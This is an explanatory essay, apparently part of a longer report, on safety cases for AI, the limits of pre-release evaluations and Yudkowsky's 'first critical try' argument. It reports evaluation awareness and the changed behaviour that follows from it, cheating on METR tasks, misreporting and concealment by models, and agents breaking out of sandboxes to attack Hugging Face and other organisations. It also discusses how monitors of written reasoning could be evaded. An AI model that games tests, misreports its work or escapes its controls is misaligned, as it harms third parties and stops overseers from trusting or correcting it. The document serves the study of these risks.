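Much of the reason to trust an aircraft is that engineers understand how each component works. Nobody understands AI models in such detail, so developers have to treat them as black boxes and try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such tests give "very low confidence" because no theory connects the measurements to a useful claim about behaviour in real use.

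*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends relying less on the model by surrounding AI components with *guards*, simpler systems that check or limit what the AI does. Engineers can build and assess a guard by ordinary methods. The cut-out switch on the blood warmer is a guard, and if it were better, engineers would need to claim less about the controller in the safety case. However, a guard has to recognise danger. A temperature limit is easy to define, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which itself requires AI.

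Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or of formal hazard analysis in the safety frameworks that companies and governments had published by 2024. The frameworks relied mostly on adversarial testing and on adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

### What the companies now claim

Developers had already promised written justifications of some kind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a company's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with the wrong goals and explains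 how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. These standards are hard to check because neither "sufficiently" nor "acceptable" specifies a failure rate or a level of confidence.

OpenAI went further after its AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

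The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines:

- The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide bad intentions.
- Engineers should attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models train, and repair the gaps they find.
- A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.
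- Developers should store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they also ask for dissenting views and a full list of residual risks. He thought they would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried in particular about relying on a list of known risks, and a list of defeaters has the same weakness.

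OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI cuts the computers off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out. Isolating the computers is much closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's advice, because it limits what a model can do whether or not the model is trustworthy. This protection weakens at release, when the model gets wider access and OpenAI has to depend more on its good behaviour.

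Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports. In them, it explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. The reports are close to safety cases in content, but a report on the level of risk need not conclude that the risk is acceptable.

| Document or review | Claim it has to support | Who checks it |
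|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reports under its Preparedness Framework | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI's documentation for training | A training run is safe enough to continue | The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| OpenAI's review at each stage | The combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach | OpenAI staff, whose decision may go to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee |
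| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The overall risk is at the level the company states | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some circumstances |

### Outside checks

Nearly everyone in the last column works for the company or sits on its board. They can still refuse a release, and OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. But the Nimrod's reviewers were also close to the project, including one whose title was independent adviser.

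OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. In safety-case terms, all four are looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, but on ITPro's description none has to judge whether the whole argument supports a release.

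Critics say the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Von Arx's complaint is serious because employees are the people most likely to know about a danger missing from the list of hazards.

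Law can make some of these checks compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses only internally. Illinois has an audit law. If an auditor only has to confirm that a company produced the documents it promised, the audit will reveal little about whether the argument in them is sound.

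Someone also has to choose the auditors. Commenting on a developer's proposal for a new industry of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. It also notes that the proposal leaves open how liability for severe harm would work, although liability is what would enforce the other duties.

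The newest proposal comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this. They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

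## What tests before release reveal about AI models

Most of the evidence for releasing an AI model comes from *evaluations*, which are tests of what the model does. Evaluators give it questions or tasks, record its answers and actions, and have a program, a person or another model grade them. A *capability* evaluation measures what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a simulated company network. An *alignment* evaluation gives the model a chance to misbehave, perhaps by claiming to have finished a job it abandoned, and measures how often it does.

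If a model fails every difficult hacking task, its developer may conclude that it could not do serious damage even if a user wanted it to. If it behaves well in tests that tempt it to cheat, the developer may conclude that it will behave well with customers. Both conclusions require representative tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a central assumption of such testing is that a model's behaviour in tests is informative about its behaviour in ordinary use.

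The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, says, "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). One reason, according to AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

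### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Developers can find out how well an evaluation predicts behaviour by making a forecast before release and comparing it with what users get. A team at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for models in the GPT-5 series:

1. They took a random sample of conversations that users had had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
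2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The share of bad replies was the forecast.
4. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For comparison they used one of OpenAI's existing evaluations, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The existing evaluation managed 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. (It covers only forbidden content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.)

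The older evaluation still has a use despite the 54%. Its deliberately difficult prompts show how a model reacts under pressure, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision but not how often the car will crash. A developer would have learned almost nothing from the evaluation about whether the next model would misbehave more often in ordinary use.

The simulation's forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, and they beat that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was useful mainly as a warning of change, since its forecasts were more accurate than the assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

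The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the system they used to run the model and the one that serves customers. They calculate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Users' requests had changed much less than the researchers might have feared.

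These results come from OpenAI's test of its own method. The team fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and even those included an improvement made after the model's release. The data left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders can try the method on a public collection of older conversations, but the typical error rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

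The method is weakest on rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one such case. By the 3/p rule, it would take 30 million simulated conversations without a catastrophe to support a claim that the rate is below that level. A popular chatbot could have that many real conversations in a short time.

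### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model distinguishes a test from real use. The easiest sign to measure is a mention of testing in the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test runs with such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they classified the situation as a test.

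Ordinary evaluations are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every type of standard evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations that began with real users' messages looked much more like real ones.

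A model's written reasoning does not always show that it recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues examined the *activations* (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) of six openly available models. They looked for a pattern that separates "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then tried it on real conversations and test questions. Given one of each, they could use the pattern to pick out the test more than 70% of the time in the part of each model where it worked best. Yet no more than 0.2% of any model's outputs clearly stated that it was in a test, and the prompts where the pattern was strongest were not reliably the ones that produced these statements.

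A score of 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%, and the pattern may partly reflect the style of test questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested. But the result shows that evaluators can't conclude a model hasn't detected a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

How much recognition matters depends on what the model does with it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 real task out of 100, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. It then misbehaves in only 1 test out of 2,000, and the probability that it gets through 3,000 tests without a single lapse is

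(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^3,000 ≈ 22%.

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure would normally justify 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. This model's real failure rate is 1 in 100, yet it has a better than one in five chance of passing all 3,000. If it recognised every test, it would pass any number of them, and the results would be no evidence of its real failure rate, just as Roxanne's ten days with her fuel gauge were no evidence that the gauge was reliable.

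A model may also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. Findings from 2026 on how often recognition changes behaviour are mixed. In the OpenAI study, a monitoring model judged that thoughts about being tested influenced decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated conversations. This finding is based on what the tested model wrote, not on a comparison of its behaviour with and without the clue that it was being tested.

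Evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a serious problem. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness in its tests than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi expects later models to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course.

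More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are much harder to build for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the responses of an agent's tools, then asked a second model to judge which of two records was real and which was simulated. At first the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator a copy of the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to networks, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. A more capable model might still spot differences that this judge missed.

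### Running out of difficult tasks

The risk that a model will recognize it is being tested matters mostly for tests of how it tends to behave. Capability tests have another weakness. They can measure the limit of a model's ability only if they include tasks the model can't do.

METR, the organisation that will assess OpenAI's largest training run, is best known for its *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures them. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, since the horizon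 measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works.

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An invented case shows why this matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks and in 21 of its 30 runs on the five longest ones, and that those all take 16 hours. If its odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length of the task doubles, its horizon is

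16 × 2^(4 × ln(7/3) ÷ (ln 9 − ln(7/3))) ≈ 91 hours.

With 24 successes instead of 21, the same calculation gives about 1,800 hours. Three more successes change the estimate twentyfold because both horizons are far longer than the longest task.

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

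| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

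Other models had the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, more than for older ones.

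The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a safety limit such as "this model cannot do a week's work unaided", the absolute figure matters more than the trend.

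Many safety claims need evidence that a model is reliable well above 50% of the time, which even a good measurement of the 50% horizon would not provide. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result.

Harder tests help for a while. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The institute said its results show only the models' minimum capabilities. To argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a developer needs to know its maximum capabilities, which a test can't establish if the model passes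 it every time.

METR added much longer tasks to its own test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Test tasks and ordinary work

Capability tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program could check. Real work is seldom like that. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that hardly any of the tasks punished mistakes or required the careful use of a scarce resource, and that none involved working with others.

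OpenAI has published figures from its researchers' real use of AI agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by November the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By contrast, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than OpenAI's newest agents, was a 50% success rate on tasks of 11.3 hours.

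In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from tests are 33 times as long as in real use at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of that gap comes from his method, since he adjusted OpenAI's figures and estimated the test horizons from a general capability index. METR's times also come from people new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

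The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's updated test included designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

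Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those writing code to run models for users. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen than for software tasks. An average over one mix of tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on a different mix.

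Overestimating a model's ability at office work is safer than underestimating it. But not every test necessarily overestimates ability. An attacker can pick the tasks a model is best at and try again after each failure, while an employer needs most of the work to be right.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, evaluators of AI agents found that some of their sandboxes were not properly closed off. They had assumed that an agent being tested in a sandbox couldn't affect anyone else's systems, much as an engine on a test stand can't strike anyone's aircraft.

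The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which began during an evaluation of hacking ability. In August METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up wrongly. The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

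These incidents undermine the idea that testing comes safely before use. If a model can attack real networks, testing that ability in a leaky sandbox already counts as use, and any harm happens before the developer decides whether to release the model. The risk of a leak is also not independent across runs, because one mistake in the set-up can expose every run in an evaluation, and a single evaluation by METR involves about 1,000.

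A leak also spoils the measurement, because once an agent reaches the scoring system, its score no longer shows how well it does the task. Evaluators can seal the environment more tightly, but an agent with no working network or outside services faces conditions unlike real use and has more clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma. It can be impossible to build an exact copy of everything an agent might touch, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks the harm the test is meant to predict. They simulate the tools as a compromise, but the simulation will be least reliable when a new model does something its predecessors never tried.

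### What a failed test is worth

Evaluations have still caught real faults. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. Because the model was shelved, nobody can check whether the tests predicted its behaviour in public use. Shelving it was still a reasonable response to the evidence, because a model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure.

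Suppose a sound model has a 1% chance of failing a set of alignment tests by accident. An unsound model has only a 10% chance of failing, because it usually recognises the tests and behaves well. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsound by ten. A pass multiplies the odds that it is sound by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. The developer should therefore take a failure very seriously, even though they would learn almost nothing from a pass.

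Other tests have caught less dramatic faults. When OpenAI's researchers retrospectively applied their simulation to GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that they knew of in the releases they studied. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests, and adjusted when it refuses. The tests also showed that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work.

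METR even took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. (OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions.)

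A clean result from a later model is therefore hard to interpret. Fewer detected faults could mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned to avoid detection, and METR says it might become more worried if detected faults largely disappeared. To tell which, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including information about how it trained the model and what its monitoring could detect. A standard evaluation before release does not give them this access.

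## When the first full test is the real use: the argument about advanced AI

Some researchers worry most about a model getting a real chance to take control away from people permanently. Even with complete access to a developer's systems, evaluators could not safely observe a model in that situation, because they would have to create the situation they want to prevent. They could simulate it instead, but the model may notice that the chance isn't real.

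A *first critical try* is the first use in which failure would be irreversible, so nobody could apply the lesson afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an argument on this idea in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone.

### Why there may be only one attempt

The argument has four parts:

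1. Someone will probably build an AI system so capable that, if it has the wrong goals, it could kill everyone or take control permanently.
2. Nobody can safely reproduce the conditions in which it could do that.
3. Developers must therefore work out their methods on weaker systems or in safer conditions. Those methods then have to keep working across a *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and those of use.
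4. The methods developers have today will probably fail in the new conditions.

If the harm is irreversible and nobody can rehearse it, engineers can't use a full test to find out beforehand whether a design is adequate. The design might still be adequate in fact, as the implosion bomb was before Trinity. Yudkowsky's conclusion that everyone will probably die also depends on his prediction that today's methods will fail, which needs its own evidence.

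He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for certainty. That is a very weak safety claim by aviation standards, yet he thinks developers are not on course to support even that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that on 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Still, he expects that people could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries. He thinks that with a textbook from 100 years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in six months.

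He thinks developers can't avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, because about two years after the first group could build a dangerous one, five others could too. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay that checks the list against four years of progress, says this is probably wrong, because making the most capable models takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, and governments could delay it for more than two years if they were serious about it.

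Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's review explains the book's comparison with space missions. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in tests, so a lander's arrival is its first full trial. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers had not perfectly anticipated what it would meet there.

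*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the Mars Observer as another example. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it should have entered orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. A short engine test on the ground does not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage without gravity. NASA could investigate the loss and build another probe, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a failure that leaves no one to do so.

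### What may change before the critical try

Yudkowsky expects a more intelligent system to have options and ways of thinking that weaker ones lack. For example, only a strong system can usefully pretend to share its developers' goals. He guesses that this kind of deception falls about midway in the order in which problems appear, so around half of them would appear only after it. Developers can try to provoke a problem early, but only if they have foreseen it.

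The best-known reply came a week later, in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He says researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those. This is a good answer about deception, but it doesn't cover a problem that arises only when a system really could win.

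Yudkowsky's main evidence that alignment will break down comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet once they had enough technology they invented contraception. The mismatch appeared late and quickly. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what a model learns. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would have turned out that way across the present range of human ability. Neither analogy is strong evidence about neural networks.

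In a later exchange with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Yudkowsky gave an example with invented numbers. In it, 24 things change between systems whose failures people can observe and a system whose failure kills the observers. Researchers notice early signs of 12 changes, and they foresee another 6 and provoke them on purpose. The last 6 take the researchers by surprise and a third of their solutions stop working, which Yudkowsky concludes would kill everyone.

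Another participant objected that the surviving two thirds might be enough. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working. Then

all five work: (2/3)⁵ ≈ 13%

at least one works: 1 − (1/3)⁵ ≈ 99.6%.

Developers need all five safeguards to work if each deals with a different danger, but only one if each could prevent any disaster alone, like five monitors that can all switch the system off. But the monitors are unlikely to fail independently. A system that learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning could get past every monitor that reads that reasoning.

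Shlegeris objected more generally that safety mechanisms often have to work in situations nobody could test, and that this is alarming only if something specific about the new situation makes them likely to fail. With an AI that could take over, the worry is that a hostile system would behave differently because it could win. Another participant compared this to a satellite that runs different code in test mode and launch mode, and that engineers can test only in test mode. Shlegeris agrees that this would be frightening. He aims to make sure beforehand that the AI isn't hostile, so that the change of situation matters much less.

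### Problems that trial and error does not reveal

Trial and error can also fail without any sudden moment of danger. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people can probably fix any AI problem they can see and keep working on, so the fatal cases are mostly those in which they can't see the problem or can't keep working on it.

One reason is that rewarding a reduction in visible problems can lead to hidden ones. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and the customers are no better off. He thinks the same thing happens with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. In one real case, a neural network learned to hold a robot hand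 in front of a ball so that a human judge thought it had grasped the ball.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works perfectly, and the design spreads around the world before anyone asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. More tests of the generator's output would not have led anyone to ask. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm.

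An AI adviser could suggest the right questions, but this would help only people who can judge its advice. Wentworth's example is a medieval lord who watches an enemy mix gunpowder from coal, brimstone and something extracted from dung. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says it lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and the obvious experiment, mixing the powder in his own yard, could cause an explosion.

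A commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't, when human feedback removes some problems and hides others, and may remove enough for people to survive. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because their customers complain. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by planting known faults in a model and counting how many are removed by training with human feedback and how many are only hidden.

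### Three reasons to trust a launch

Soares asks people to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and are at least 50% confident that it will end the danger from AI. Why do they think so? He sorts the possible answers into three groups:

- *They have checked its outputs.* For this, people must be able to tell from a plan what will happen. If the plan is a long string of DNA for building a tiny factory, they may not be able to confirm that the factory makes only what it should. And if the plan is to run experiments and then decide what to do, most of the decisions come later.
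- *They understand its thinking.* They would need to know which options it considered and why it chose this one. But developers train models instead of building them piece by piece, and have little grasp of how they think.
- *They have precedent.* The system has done many similar tasks, and its developers have corrected the faults. The new task then has to be similar enough to the old ones. Soares knows of no task that would end the danger and also has safe equivalents for practice, and he expects a system that clever to notice when the stakes are real.

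He thinks all three approaches are likely to fail, though he is least sure about understanding. Some researchers hope to combine them. Christiano, for example, once planned, roughly, to build a system's reasoning from short steps like those of human thought. People would have precedent for each step, so they could understand the whole. Soares doubts that developers will build the first AGI this way.

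Christiano is more hopeful about checking outputs, because in almost every field of research, verifying work is much easier than producing it. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* offers some support from computer security. By April 2026, AI models were much better at this work than the essay's writer, but he would have understood almost everything they could do if they had explained it to him. Yudkowsky, however, worries about a system that tries to mislead the people checking it. Experience with honest explanations is weak evidence of how well people would detect dishonest ones.

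Soares's pessimism about precedent also depends on his assumption that an early AGI could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He admits he has trouble picturing a slower transition, and says he is not the right person to ask where confidence would come from if the transition were slow.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks engineers in other fields already know how to justify confidence. In 2021 he called it "one of the dumbest mistakes" for people worried about AI to reject those fields' safety practices. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of specifications for how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

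Steven Byrnes, the physicist whose colleagues built part of the Parker Solar Probe, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. The engineers' method begins with knowing exactly what a device must do. A sensor, for instance, has to report one quantity every few milliseconds, with noise within a stated limit. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that starts a company and runs it for years without help. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one knew how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable precisely because nobody could tell it in advance what to do.

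A specification could instead list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that follows only the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that follows the spirit needs only a single rule against doing bad things. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will follow the spirit of its rules, whether it has one rule or 300 pages of them.

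Some of his readers thought specifications could do more than this. One pointed out that companies already write long ones for their chatbots, and another said that current models mostly behave well under them. A third recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the unacceptable outcomes and the system states that could lead to them. Cutting a model off from the internet during training, as OpenAI does, is a measure of this kind, but it is much less useful for an AI that has to run a company.

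Byrnes thinks AI developers need the engineers' discipline. He calls its practices the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a new situation. Developers would still need a deep understanding of their system, and safe tests with measurements that could prove that understanding wrong. He supposes the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write one. He also doubts AI companies have the ability, time or even desire to do this work.

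One commenter suggested aiming for narrower claims, such as 99.99% success in resisting a certain kind of attack. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car that is 99.99% reliable on a dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres per hour but could be useless at high speed in cold rain. He has a point, but a narrow claim can still support part of a safety case if the condition it covers is the same in real use. A password check, for example, works the same way whatever the AI is planning.

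Another commenter hoped to build a reliable system from many copies of an AI, of which perhaps one in 1,000 misbehaves. As with separately written versions of a program, this works only if the copies rarely fail together. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to fail for the same reasons. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether gradual progress removes the leap

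Christiano's most important disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the size of the distribution shift. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require developers to apply a method developed on a weak system directly to a superintelligent one, because they keep training as intelligence gradually increases. He expects that by the time any system could overpower humanity with technology nobody else has, earlier systems will have done things almost as impressive. A system could not easily hide its abilities until then, since training selects for models that show what they can do. The earlier systems could also speed up alignment research. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, he expects each advance to add a little capability and be widely used in the economy before the next one builds on it.

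Progress so far has fitted this picture fairly well. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* finds no sharp jump in ability, although developers already use AI heavily in their own research. The methods used on GPT-5.4 only have to carry over from about GPT-5.2, not from GPT-3, and then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Christiano also correctly predicted that developers would train models on many short tasks and combine the skills in larger projects.

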